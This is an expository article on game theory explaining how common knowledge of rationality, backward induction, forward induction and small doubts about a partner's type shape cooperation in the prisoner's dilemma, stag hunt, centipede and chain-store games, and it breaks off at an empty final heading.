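# Trust and cooperation in games without common knowledge of rationality

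## Common knowledge of rationality and what it predicts

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results also depend on what other people choose. Most of its standard predictions about cooperation assume common knowledge of rationality, which means that every player is rational, every player knows this, every player knows that every player knows it, and so on without end. A player is rational if they choose the action with the highest expected payoff given their beliefs. Payoffs can include concern for others, so a rational player need not be selfish.

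Common knowledge of rationality is a strong assumption, and when it fails, cooperation can become more or less likely. A player who doubts that the other is rational may find it worthwhile to cooperate where the standard theory implies that it isn't. The same doubt can also prevent cooperation between two people who would have cooperated if each had been sure the other was rational.

### Three games

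In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation studied the game in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. In each cell below, Ann's payoff comes first.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
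| **Ann defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Ann does better by defecting whether Bob cooperates (5 rather than 3) or defects (1 rather than 0), and Bob is in the same position. Yet both prefer mutual cooperation, which gives them 3 each, to mutual defection, which gives them 1 each.

The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a hare alone. The payoffs here come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997).

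| | Bob hunts stag | Bob hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Ann hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In the stag hunt, no player gains by betraying a partner who cooperates. The risk is hunting stag alone, so some writers call the game an assurance game or a trust dilemma.

The centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in the early 1980s, unfolds move by move. Ann and Bob take turns, and at each turn the mover either stops the game or passes. Each pass adds 2 to the total but exposes the passer to a loss of 1 if the other player stops next. A four-move version, with payoffs from Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, looks like this:

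| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at move 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Bob stops at move 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Ann stops at move 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Bob stops at move 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Nobody stops | 6 | 5 |

### Common knowledge, level by level

A fact can be known to everyone without being common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of two diners at a picnic who both have barbecue sauce on their faces. Each sees the other's face but not their own, so both know that somebody is messy, but neither can tell whether the other knows it, because their own face might be clean. The cook then announces that at least one person is messy and keeps ringing a bell until the messy diners have wiped their faces. Nobody moves at the first ring. Each diner reasons that the other would have acted then if only one of them were messy, so both wipe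 their faces at the second. The announcement told them nothing new about the faces, but it made the fact that somebody was messy common knowledge. The higher levels of knowledge this created, such as each knowing that the other knew, allowed them to act.

The formal definition builds the same tower. Write K(A) for the event that every player knows A. Then K(K(A)) is the event that every player knows that every player knows A, and so on upwards. A is common knowledge when A holds and every level of the tower holds with it:

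CK(A) = A and K(A) and K(K(A)) and K(K(K(A))) and so on.

If A is the statement "all players are rational", then common knowledge of A is common knowledge of rationality. Writers often confuse it with two much weaker assumptions. The first is that the players are rational. This is enough to predict defection in a prisoner's dilemma played once. Defecting gives Ann a higher payoff whichever choice Bob makes, so she needs to know her own payoffs but nothing about Bob.

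The other is that the players know each other to be rational. David Hume described a case in 1740 that depends on it. Two farmers have corn that ripens on different days, and each needs the other's help with the harvest. Suppose the exchange has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and Ann moves first. If she helps, Bob then gets 3 by repaying her and 5 by staying at home. Ann knows that Bob is rational and knows the payoffs, so she expects to get 0 if she helps. She therefore refuses, and both get 1. Her own rationality alone does not require this. If she thought Bob would repay her with a probability of more than 1/3, helping would be her best choice, because she would get 3 if he repaid her and 0 if he didn't, compared with a certain 1 from refusing. In most of these models, trust means the probability a player gives to the other side reciprocating.

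### Backward induction

Hume's farmers reason backward from the last move, and this method, called backward induction, also applies to longer games. A player works out the best last move first, then the best move before it given that answer, and so on back to the start. In the four-move centipede game, each step back requires one more layer of knowledge about the players' rationality.

| Move | Payoff from stopping, and from passing | What the mover must know about rationality |
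|---|---|---|
| 4 (Bob) | 6, and 5 | Nothing about Ann |
| 3 (Ann) | 4, and 3 | Bob is rational |
| 2 (Bob) | 4, and 3 | Ann is rational and knows that Bob is rational |
| 1 (Ann) | 2, and 1 | Bob knows that Ann is rational, and Bob knows that Ann knows that Bob is rational |

Ann therefore stops at once and the players get 2 and 1, although payoffs of 6 and 5 were available. This reasoning requires a chain of three "knows" in a game of four moves and ninety-nine in a game of a hundred. The players also need matching layers of knowledge about the payoffs. Common knowledge supplies every layer, however long the game is.

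Robert Aumann turned the argument into a theorem in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995). It covers finite games of perfect information, in which players move one at a time and see every earlier move, provided that no player gets the same payoff at two different endings. If rationality is common knowledge in such a game, the players reach the backward-induction outcome. Rationality here means that each player would choose rationally at every one of their moves, even those that everybody knows will never come up. *Common Knowledge as a Coinductive Modality* describes Venanzio Capretta's later computer-checked proof.

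Aumann found that a weaker assumption is enough to predict that the centipede game ends at the first move. When play starts, it need only be common knowledge that the players will choose rationally at the moves they actually reach. Suppose that under this assumption play could reach move 3 but never go further. Then at move 2 Bob would know that Ann will stop at move 3, leaving him with 3, when he could get 4 by stopping himself. A rational Bob would stop, so move 3 cannot be the furthest point. The same reasoning rules out every point except the first move.

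The theorem also holds under a weaker condition than common knowledge of rationality. *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction* (Balkenborg and Winter, 1997) identifies the weakest sufficient condition on rationality, called forward knowledge of rationality. Each player is rational and knows that the players who move later are rational and have the same forward-looking knowledge. Nobody needs to know anything about those who have already moved. In one of the paper's examples, the second mover thinks the first might take a plainly inferior action. Common knowledge of rationality fails there, but a rational first mover who knows the second is rational still makes the backward-induction move. If backward induction fails, the first mover either is irrational or does not know that everyone later will act rationally.

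Dekel and Gul argue in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* that a formal model of common knowledge of rationality does not lead to this outcome. Much of the disagreement over this result is about what a player should conclude from a move that rational play rules out.

### Ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose Ann and Bob play the prisoner's dilemma ten times and both know that the tenth round is the last. Rationality alone is enough to make each defect in round 10, because no later rounds remain. In round 9, each must know that the other is rational in order to foresee that the other will defect in round 10 whatever happens now. In round 8, each must also know that the other knows they are rational. The argument for defecting in round 1 needs nine layers of such knowledge, and the players must keep all nine whatever they see during the game. Both then defect in every round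 and earn 10 points each, whereas steady cooperation would have earned them 30 each.

Aumann's theorem does not cover the repeated game, though the argument resembles the one for the centipede game. The theorem applies to games of perfect information, and here the players move in each round without seeing each other's choice. Defection in every round follows instead from Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that are each a best reply to the other.

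The ten-round game has many Nash equilibria, including some in which cooperation would be rewarded if it ever occurred, but in all of them both players defect in every round. If someone did cooperate during play, there would be a last round in which this happened. A player who cooperated in that round could have gained at least 1 point by defecting, getting 5 instead of 3 or 1 instead of 0. Both players were defecting in the later rounds anyway, for 1 point each, and a player who keeps defecting always gets at least that much. Defecting from that round on would therefore have given the player a higher total, so the original strategy was not a best reply.

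That proof doesn't depend on what the players know about each other's rationality. In a two-player game, Nash equilibrium requires each player to choose a best response to a correct belief about what the other will do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), common knowledge of rationality is neither necessary nor sufficient for Nash equilibrium. If Ann expects Bob to defect in all ten rounds, she should defect too, whether or not he is rational. Doubt about his rationality can make cooperation possible only if it changes what she expects him to do.

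### Where the assumption leaves the outcome open

In games with simultaneous moves, rational players who commonly believe each other to be rational will choose only strategies that survive the repeated deletion of strictly dominated strategies. This general result goes back to work by Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce in 1984. A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy does better against everything the opponent might do. The procedure deletes all such strategies, then deletes any that have become dominated in the smaller game, and continues until no dominated strategies remain.

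The first deletion leaves only defection in the prisoner's dilemma, but the procedure deletes nothing in the stag hunt, because hunting stag is best against a partner who hunts stag and hunting hare is best against one who hunts hare. Both equilibria therefore survive. Even Ann hunting stag alone is consistent with common knowledge of rationality, since she can be rational and still be wrong about what Bob will do.

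Her best choice depends on how much she trusts Bob to hunt stag. If she thinks he will do so with probability p, her expected payoff is 4p from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare, so she should hunt stag when p is above 3/4. If she has no idea what he will do and treats both choices as equally likely, she should hunt hare. Knowing that Bob is rational does not help her much, because his best choice also depends on what he expects her to do.

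Endless repetition opens up the prisoner's dilemma too. Let the probability of another round, after each one, be δ. John Nash, commenting on Flood and Dresher's work, pointed out that this amounts to discounting future payoffs at a fixed rate, and that cooperation can then be an equilibrium. The strategy he described now goes by the name of grim: cooperate until the other player defects, then defect for ever. Against a grim player, continued cooperation is worth 3/(1 − δ). Defecting at once brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

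3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, that is, when δ ≥ 1/2.

So if the game is at least as likely to go on as to end, two perfectly rational players who know everything about each other can cooperate throughout. They can also defect throughout, which is an equilibrium at every δ. More generally, by the folk theorem, when players care enough about the future, any achievable pair of average payoffs can arise in equilibrium if it gives each player more than they could secure alone, which in this game means more than 1. Common knowledge of rationality does not determine which of these equilibria the players will reach.

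### Types and updating

John Harsanyi provided a way to model players' doubts about each other in 1967–68. Each player has a type, which consists of private characteristics such as payoffs, and the other players assign probabilities to the types they might be facing. A behavioural type follows a fixed rule whatever the payoffs, such as never stopping in a centipede game. As the game goes on, players revise their probabilities by Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of a type when that type was more likely than the others to make the move just observed.

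The usual solution is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which every strategy is a best reply at every point of the game, given the player's beliefs, and those beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. In the four-move centipede, for example, suppose that Bob is rational and that Ann is rational with probability 0.8 and otherwise a type that never stops. Both players know these odds, but only Ann knows her type.

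Bob stops if play reaches move 4, and a rational Ann stops at move 3, as before. At move 2, Bob gets 4 by stopping. If he passes, he gets 6 if Ann never stops and 3 if she is rational. If he assigns probability q to the never-stopping type, his expected payoff from passing is 3 + 3q, so he is indifferent at q = 1/3.

At move 1 a rational Ann cannot simply stop. If she always did, a pass would prove her to be the other type, Bob would pass in reply, and she would regret having taken 2 when 4 was within reach. Nor can she always pass: Bob would learn nothing from it, q would stay at 0.2, and he would stop and leave her with 1. In equilibrium she passes half the time. Bayes' rule then gives

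q = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3,

which makes Bob indifferent. Bob for his part passes with probability 1/3, so that a rational Ann expects 4 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 2 from passing, exactly what stopping would bring. Counting both types, Ann now passes at the first move 60 per cent of the time. With no doubt about her rationality the figure was zero.

### How the assumption can fail

The most obvious failure is that a player does not reason all the way back to the first move. Flood and Dresher's subjects were not novices, yet they did not always defect over their hundred rounds. Nash attributed this to the difficulty of reasoning backwards through such a long game. Few people stop at the first move in centipede experiments, either.

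The players may instead all be rational without this being common knowledge. Ann may be unsure whether Bob is rational, or she may know that he is but be unsure whether he knows that she is. Mistaken beliefs about rationality are not always harmful. The philosopher David Lewis considered two people who coordinate successfully because each wrongly takes the other for an automaton that will play its part regardless. In a stag hunt, two players with that false belief would both hunt the stag and catch it.

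Balkenborg and Winter stress that Aumann's theorem also assumes common knowledge of the payoffs, and that games with even slightly uncertain payoffs can have equilibria very different from the backward-induction solution. They cite Aumann's own observation that a small lack of common knowledge of rationality can have the same effect.

Finally, the assumption can fail in the middle of a game. If rationality is common knowledge and Ann still passes at move 1 of the centipede, Bob sees a move to which he had given probability zero. Bayes' rule does not apply to such events, so he has to decide what to think of her without it.

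## What a player should conclude from a move that rational play excludes

Removing the last move from the four-move centipede game leaves a shorter version in which Ann moves, then Bob, then Ann again.

| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at move 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Bob stops at move 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Ann stops at move 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Nobody stops | 3 | 6 |

Under backward induction, Ann again stops at once, since she would stop at move 3 and Bob would therefore stop at move 2. Her choice depends on what she predicts Bob would do if she passed. But the theory excludes passing, so if Bob saw her pass, he might no longer expect her to choose rationally at move 3. As in the four-move game, he should pass if he thinks the probability that she will pass again is above 1/3. If he did, Ann would get 4 instead of 2, so passing would have been better for her.

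Dekel and Gul trace this paradox to the hidden assumption that Bob stays certain of Ann's rationality even after play reaches a point that this certainty should have ruled out. Bob also can't tell from her pass what went wrong. The logicians Pacuit and Roy list two explanations. Ann may have made a mistake, or she may be rational but have doubts about Bob. If she made a mistake, she might make another, but if she is rational and only misjudged Bob, she will stop at move 3.

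### Aumann's answer

*A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) describes Aumann's model, which has a set of possible states of the world. Each state fixes a full plan for every player, including what they would do at moves nobody expects to reach. Players know their own plans but may be unable to tell some states apart. A player is irrational at a move if they know that another plan would give them a higher payoff from there on.

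The theorem assumes what Aumann calls substantive rationality, which requires a player to choose rationally even at moves the player knows will never come up. Material rationality requires this only at the moves that play reaches.

If substantive rationality is common knowledge, Ann must plan to stop at move 3, whether or not the game gets there, and the other plans follow by backward induction. Nobody passes in any state that fits this assumption, so Bob never has to interpret a pass.

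Material rationality is not enough in some games. In *The Power of Paradox*, Brandenburger (2001) uses a game with the same three moves but different payoffs, in which both players want to reach the end.

| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at move 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Bob stops at move 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Ann stops at move 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody stops | 3 | 3 |

Suppose Ann stops at move 1 because she knows that Bob would stop at move 2, and Bob would do so because he knows that she would stop at move 3. Stopping at move 3 would be irrational, since Ann would get 0 instead of 3. But play never reaches that move, so both players are materially rational, and they get 2 each. If both were substantively rational, this could not happen, and they would get 3 each.

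However, in the centipede game, common knowledge of material rationality is enough, and Aumann saw this result as a way to avoid the dispute over what players would do at moves they never reach. The proof assumes that players know at the start that everyone will be rational, but whether a choice is rational depends on what the player knows when making it.

Aumann uses three states of the three-move centipede game to show that a plan can be rational given what a player knows at the start but not after a move has been made. In state α, Ann passes at move 1 and would stop at move 3. In β and γ, she stops at move 1 but would have passed at move 3. Bob plans to pass at move 2 in α and β and to stop in γ. At the start he cannot tell α from β, so he does not know that stopping would be better for him, because in β Ann would pass at move 3 and he would get 6. Given what they know at the start, neither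 player is making a mistake, even though play reaches move 3 in α. Once Ann has passed, however, Bob can rule out β. He then knows that she will stop at move 3, so passing is no longer rational for him.

### A pass as evidence

Ken Binmore had questioned backward induction since 1987, and Aumann's defence did not satisfy him. In *Rationality and Backward Induction*, he argues that a player who deviates from rational play has given evidence of irrationality, which the others would be foolish to ignore, so a useful model of a player must allow for irrational behaviour. He also reports Aumann's insistence that the theorem does not cover what players would do if they left the backward-induction path. Binmore considers this concession fatal, because Ann can judge whether stopping is wise only by considering what would happen if she passed.

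Binmore points out a second Nash equilibrium of the three-move centipede. In it, Ann stops at once, but Bob would pass with probability 1/3 if he got to move. As in the earlier example with types, this probability makes Ann indifferent between stopping and passing, so passing would be equally rational for her. Bob's plan doesn't lower his payoff because Ann stops before he can move.

Binmore considers this equilibrium more relevant than the one in which Bob would certainly stop, and introducing a small doubt about Ann's rationality gives his view some support. If there is a 0.01 probability that Ann is a type that never stops, then in the perfect Bayesian equilibrium a rational Ann passes about 2 per cent of the time, and Bob responds to a pass by passing with probability 1/3. As the doubt shrinks towards zero, so does the probability that a rational Ann passes, but Bob's probability of passing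 in response stays at 1/3. Binmore therefore sees no sharp break between perfect common knowledge of rationality and a slight lack of it.

Reny (1995), in *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games*, argues that a player can rationally depart from backward induction even if everyone's rationality is common belief at the start. Rationality need not remain common belief after a surprising move, and Reny shows that it cannot remain so throughout every possible play. In the three-move centipede, suppose rationality were still common belief at move 2. Bob would stop, and Ann would have known this, so her pass would have been irrational, contradicting the supposition. Ann may even pass to end Bob's confidence in her rationality.

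Brandenburger works out such a bluff. Ann passes, planning to stop at move 3. She believes that Bob sees a 1/2 probability that she will pass again, which would make passing worth 4.5 to him and stopping only 4. In fact, Bob is sure that she will stop, so he stops first and she gets 1. Both players are rational and each believes that the other is, but Ann wrongly thinks that Bob doubts her rationality.

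The paradox also depends on how many layers of knowledge the players have. *Backward Induction without Common Knowledge* points out that backward induction needs less than common knowledge of rationality, and the extra knowledge can make the theory inconsistent at some point in the game. Bob needs to know only that Ann is rational. If she passes, he can suppose that she doesn't know how much he knows about her, and still expect her to stop at move 3. He can't suppose this if their rationality is common knowledge.

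Some defenders of backward induction accept much of this criticism. In *Grappling With the Centipede*, Rabinowicz describes the standard objection that backward induction requires players to expect rational choices at every possible move, and to expect this confidence to survive anything that happens, including irrational play. Rabinowicz finds both expectations doubtful but defends backward induction for games in which the first move it recommends ends play. For the centipede, it is enough that confidence lasts until someone makes an irrational move. Passing at move 1 then cannot be rational, because if it were, Bob would still trust Ann's rationality and would stop, leaving her with 1 instead of the 2 she would have got by stopping first.

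The difficulty is that once passing counts as irrational, Bob may react to it in any way at all, including by passing himself. Reny (1992), in *Rationality in Extensive-Form Games*, pictures game theory as a book that tells any player what is rational, and asks whether it could ever recommend anything except backward induction. Kaushik Basu proved in 1990 that no theory of this kind can meet four plausible requirements, which Dekel and Gul set out:

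- Rational players choose what is best for them at every move.
- Players remain certain that the others are rational until they see a move that no rational plan contains.
- After such a move, they can no longer rule out anything the irrational player might do.
- The theory must allow any course of action that could pay at least as much as one it recommends.

If passing is irrational under the theory, then Ann's pass could make Bob doubt that she is rational, so he might pass too and she might get 4. By the last requirement, the theory must then allow passing. But if passing is allowed, Bob remains certain that Ann is rational after she passes, so he stops, and she should not have passed.

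### Knowledge and probability-one belief

Dekel and Gul avoid this circle by separating knowledge from certainty and allowing players to be certain of each other's plans but not to know them. Nobody can know something false, so if Bob knows that Ann will stop, a pass is impossible in the model, and it makes no sense to ask how he would react to one. Certainty means giving something a probability of one, and a player can be certain of something and still be wrong. A surprise is an event that a player was certain would not happen but did not know to be impossible.

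Rationality can now be common certainty at the start even though Ann passes. Bob is certain that she will stop at once, but if she passes, he will expect her to pass again, so his plan to pass in that case is rational. Ann is certain that he has this plan, so she passes, intending to stop at move 3. Each starts out certain that the other is rational, that the other is certain of this too, and so on without limit. Bob is wrong only about what Ann expects him to do. Basu's last requirement did not allow a rational player to surprise another in this way.

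Elchanan Ben-Porath identified which strategies are consistent with common certainty of rationality at the start, in games of perfect information without ties. His procedure first deletes every weakly dominated strategy, meaning one that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. It then deletes only strictly dominated strategies, repeating until none remain. In the three-move centipede, the first round removes only Ann's plan to pass twice, which is never better for her than passing and then stopping. Bob's plan to pass is now never better than stopping, but it survives because it is just as good if Ann stops at once. Ann's plan to pass and then stop also survives. Together these two plans give the players 4 and 3, instead of the 2 and 1 they get under backward induction.

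Bob's choice therefore depends on a belief that played no part in his calculations before the surprise. If he was certain that Ann would stop at move 1, we can compare two rules he might use to revise his beliefs when she passes.

| What Bob concludes from the pass | Probability of a second pass | Bob's expected payoff from stopping, and from passing | What Ann gets by passing |
|---|---|---|---|
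| Ann slipped once and will choose rationally at move 3 | 0 | 4, and 3 | 1 |
| Ann is irrational and equally likely to stop or pass | 1/2 | 4, and 4.5 | 4 |

Ann gets 2 by stopping at once, so she stops if she expects Bob to interpret a pass as a slip, and passes if she expects him to interpret it as a sign that she is irrational. Bayes' rule does not determine which conclusion Bob should draw.

Backward induction fits the view, which Dekel and Gul credit to Reinhard Selten, that a past deviation was a slip and is unlikely to recur. Battigalli and De Vito (2021), in *Beliefs, Plans, and Perceived Intentions in Dynamic Games*, make this precise by separating what players plan from what they do. Their players plan optimally, and after any sequence of moves they believe that the others will follow their plans from then on. If everyone believes this about everyone else at every point, believes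 that everyone else believes it, and so on without end, they all plan as backward induction requires. No move can refute these beliefs, because they concern how people think, not what they do.

### Strong belief in rationality

Bob could also treat the pass as deliberate and ask what a rational Ann might have been trying to achieve. Game theorists call this forward induction. *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning* (Battigalli and Siniscalchi, 2002) bases it on strong belief. A player strongly believes something if they are certain of it at the start and remain certain as long as the evidence is compatible with it.

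Suppose Bob strongly believes that Ann is rational. If she passes in the three-move centipede, the only rational explanation is that she expected him to pass and meant to stop at move 3, so he stops. If Ann knows he reasons this way, she stops at once. If she passes anyway, Bob stops believing that she foresaw his reasoning but still believes she is rational. Players in this theory always believe each other to be as sophisticated as the moves so far allow. Battigalli and Siniscalchi prove that, in games of perfect information without ties, common strong belief in rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome. The players may still have different plans for moves they never reach, because they explain surprises differently.

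The proof requires a model that includes every belief a player could hold, and Brandenburger's game with 3 each at the end shows why. Suppose the model contains only an Ann who is certain that Bob would stop. Every plan that starts with a pass is irrational for her, so if she passes, Bob has no rational explanation for it. He may then expect her to stop at move 3, and this keeps both players at 2 each. If the model also contains an Ann who expects Bob to pass, passing twice is rational for her. Passing and then stopping is never rational, because it brings her at most 1 when she could have had 2. Bob now has a rational explanation for a pass, so he passes too, and they get 3 each. When some beliefs are missing from the model, common strong belief in rationality leads to a different solution concept, which Battigalli and Friedenberg (2012), in *Forward induction reasoning revisited*, call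 extensive-form best response sets.

Doubts about Ann's rationality have opposite effects in the two games. In both, Bob should pass if he thinks the probability that Ann will pass at move 3 is above 1/3. In the centipede game, a rational Ann would stop at move 3, so doubt raises that probability and can lead Bob to cooperate. In the other game, a rational Ann would pass, so doubt lowers the probability and can stop him from cooperating.

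### Mathematics and meaning

At a conference in 1998, Aumann stated the theorem that common knowledge of substantive rationality implies the backward-induction solution, and the philosopher Robert Stalnaker stated the theorem that it does not. Halpern's *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* shows that both were right, using a model that can yield either result. Aumann and Stalnaker disagreed about what it means to say that a player *would* be rational on reaching a given move. Aumann requires Bob's plan for move 2 to be rational given what he knows about Ann before she moves, whereas Stalnaker considers what Bob would believe if he had seen her pass, which may be different.

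Common knowledge of substantive rationality, in Aumann's sense, leads to backward induction. Common certainty of rationality at the start of the game does not. Common strong belief in rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome if the model contains every possible belief. Binmore thinks that proofs of these results teach little, because the dispute is almost always about whether a model is the right one rather than whether someone has analysed it correctly.

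The remaining disagreement is about what rationality requires of a player who has just been surprised. In *Common Knowledge of Rationality in Extensive Games*, de Bruin (2008) criticises both sides. He argues that Aumann's defence treats the whole game as a single event but uses a principle of rationality that does not fit this treatment. Reny's side allows for surprises by treating the game as something that unfolds over time, but de Bruin thinks it has the players revise their beliefs in implausible ways.

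## Cooperation from a small doubt about the partner's type

The disputes about surprising moves arise because the players start out certain of each other's rationality. If Ann thinks from the beginning that Bob might be a type that cooperates, she assigns his cooperation a positive probability, and Bayes' rule determines what she should conclude from it. Four economists used this idea to explain why people cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma even when they know which round is the last.

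*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) assumes that Bob is almost certainly rational but has a small probability of being a tit-for-tat type, which cooperates in the first round and then copies Ann's previous choice. Everyone knows that Ann is rational. The paper proves that if the game is long enough, even a tiny probability of the tit-for-tat type leads both players to cooperate in nearly every round. As long as Ann cannot rule out that Bob is this type, a rational Bob gains by behaving as if he were, and Ann gains by cooperating with him. Bob's reputation is what Ann believes about his type after seeing how he has played.

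### How much doubt Ann needs

In a simpler version, Bob plays tit-for-tat with probability q and otherwise defects in every round. The game has N rounds and the same payoffs as before. In each round, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Ann can either cooperate until the last round and defect there, switching to defection earlier if Bob defects, or defect in every round.

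| Ann's total | Bob plays tit-for-tat | Bob always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate until the last round** | 3N + 2 | N − 1 |
| **Defect throughout** | N + 4 | N |

If Bob is a defector, trying to cooperate costs Ann 1 point. If he plays tit-for-tat, it gains her 2N − 2 points. Cooperating is therefore the better plan when

q(2N − 2) > 1 − q, that is, when q > 1/(2N − 1).

The threshold is 1/19, or about 5.3 per cent, in a game of ten rounds and 0.5 per cent in a game of a hundred rounds. A longer game makes cooperation more valuable without making it riskier, since Bob can exploit Ann only once before she stops cooperating.

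But a rational Bob who knows about Ann's doubt would not defect in every round. If he defects in round 1 of a ten-round game while she cooperates, he gets 5, but she then knows he isn't the tit-for-tat type. Both defect from then on, and he ends up with 14. If he imitates tit-for-tat until the last round and Ann cooperates as long as he does, he gets at least 28. His imitation also makes cooperating less risky for Ann, so a smaller doubt is enough for her to cooperate.

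The size of this effect is easiest to work out when Ann moves first in each round and Bob sees her choice before he replies. In the last round a rational Bob defects, so Ann cooperates only if q is at least 1/3, like the first farmer in Hume's example. If two rounds are left and q is below 1/3, a rational Bob randomises, for the same reasons as a rational Ann in the centipede game with types. He cooperates just often enough that a cooperative reply raises Ann's belief to exactly 1/3. The total probability of a cooperative reply is therefore 3q, by Bayes' rule.

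A cooperative reply gives Ann 3 now and an expected 1 in the last round, where she is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. A betrayal gives her 0 now and 1 in the last round. Cooperating is therefore worth

4 × 3q + 1 × (1 − 3q) = 1 + 9q,

while defecting in both rounds is worth 2, so she cooperates if q is at least 1/9. Each further round divides the threshold by 3 again. With ten rounds to go it is 1 in 59,049. If a rational Bob never cooperated, it would be 1 in 21.

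Suppose q is 1 per cent in this ten-round game. Both players cooperate for certain in the first five rounds. Ann learns nothing about Bob from these rounds, because both of his types cooperate. In round 6 a rational Bob begins to betray her with some probability. Each time he doesn't, her belief that he plays tit-for-tat rises, but so does the belief she needs to keep cooperating, and from round 7 she cooperates only half the time. The first defection by either player ends cooperation for good. A hundred-round game would have 95 rounds of cooperation, followed by the same five-round endgame.

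### A limit on defection

In the original model the players choose simultaneously, and the last rounds become so complicated that Kreps and colleagues do not describe an equilibrium in full. Instead, they prove what must happen in every sequential equilibrium, a slightly stricter concept than perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In their argument, restated with the payoffs used here, scores are measured in points above the 1 per round that mutual defection brings.

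1. Once it is common knowledge that Bob is rational, both players defect until the end, by backward induction. Neither gets any extra points.
2. If Ann defects, Bob defects in the next round, whatever his type. Cooperating would prove that he isn't playing tit-for-tat.
3. With n rounds left, Ann can cooperate until Bob defects and then stop. This brings her 2n extra points against tit-for-tat and costs her at most 1 otherwise, so she can expect at least 2qn − 1. If she has just defected, she must first win back Bob's cooperation, and can expect at least 2q(n − 1) − 2.
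4. A rational Bob can play tit-for-tat himself. Ann does at least as well against him if he does, and his total is then never more than 5 points below hers. He can therefore expect at least 2q(n − 1) − 7.
5. If Bob defects after Ann has cooperated, he gets at most 4 extra points now and none later. If he cooperates, he loses at most 1 now and can expect at least 2q(n − 2) − 7 from the remaining rounds.

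Comparing the two sides of step 5 shows that a rational Bob is certain to play tit-for-tat while more than 2 + 6/q rounds remain. During that time Ann loses by defecting, because Bob will answer each defection with his own. The number of rounds in which anyone defects therefore has an upper limit that depends on the payoffs and q but not on the length of the game. Some equilibria may still include early defections that hurt both players. If we exclude every equilibrium for which another makes at least one player better off and neither worse off, nobody defects while more than 3 + 6/q rounds remain.

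If q is 1 per cent, this limit allows defection only in the last 603 rounds. That is more than half of a thousand-round game but less than a thousandth of a million-round game. For a ten-round game, the limit implies nothing. It is also far from tight. In an example from Kreps and colleagues with slightly different payoffs, the formula allows defection in the last ten rounds even if Bob is certain to play tit-for-tat, although Ann should then defect only in the last round.

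### Doubts about doubts, and doubts about payoffs

Ann and Bob can cooperate even if Ann has no doubt about Bob's type. Suppose that Bob is rational and Ann knows it, but Bob isn't sure that she knows. Kreps and colleagues show that he will still imitate tit-for-tat until near the end, hoping that she is deceived, and Ann will pretend to be deceived because she does better that way. They also cooperate if Bob knows that Ann knows, but she isn't sure that he does. Bob then has no hope of fooling her, but he imitates tit-for-tat because she may still find it worthwhile to play along. This chain can be extended indefinitely, and cooperation until near the end remains rational as long as it is not common knowledge that Bob isn't the tit-for-tat type.

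A second version of the model replaces the tit-for-tat type with a type that prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperative partner. Each player thinks there is a small chance that the other is of this type. Two players of this type would be in a stag hunt. This version has an equilibrium in which even players with ordinary payoffs cooperate until the last few rounds, and each takes any defection as proof that the other has ordinary payoffs too.

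However, payoff doubts are a weaker basis for cooperation. They support it only if each player is unsure of the other's payoffs. If everyone knows that Bob has ordinary payoffs, both players defect throughout, whatever he thinks of Ann. Even when the doubts are mutual, some equilibria have no lasting cooperation. Two players who would each prefer mutual cooperation may fail to reach it because neither expects the other to cooperate, which *Explaining cooperation in the finitely repeated simultaneous and sequential prisoner's dilemma game* (2016) calls the assurance problem. In its model, each player attaches a private premium, possibly negative, to mutual cooperation and learns about the other's premium from how they play, so repeated play can reduce the problem.

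### When the imitated type is aggressive

The four economists had developed their method in two earlier papers, one by David Kreps and Robert Wilson and the other by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts. Both papers were about Reinhard Selten's chain-store puzzle. A chain store has a monopoly in each of several towns, and in each town in turn a new competitor decides whether to enter the market. If one enters, the store can share the market or start a price war that hurts them both. In the last town the store has no future competitors to deter, so it shares, and by backward induction it never fights anyone. Yet it seems obvious that the store would want to fight early to discourage later competitors.

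A small doubt about the store's type makes this sensible. Suppose a competitor gains as much from entering peacefully as it loses in a price war, and that a monopoly in one town is worth more to the store than a price war costs. In the last town, the competitor stays out if it believes there is more than a 1/2 chance that the store is a type that always fights. With two towns left, the threshold falls to 1/4, because an ordinary store will sometimes fight to protect its reputation. With ten towns left, it is 1 in 1,024. If a competitor entered early on, an ordinary store would fight.

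The calculation is almost the same as the one for Ann and Bob, but here the doubt benefits only the store, because competitors stay out of markets that it would have shared with them if they had been sure it was rational. The effect of the doubt therefore depends on which type the players consider possible. Models of AI developers use a type that never stops racing in a similar way.

### Almost any outcome

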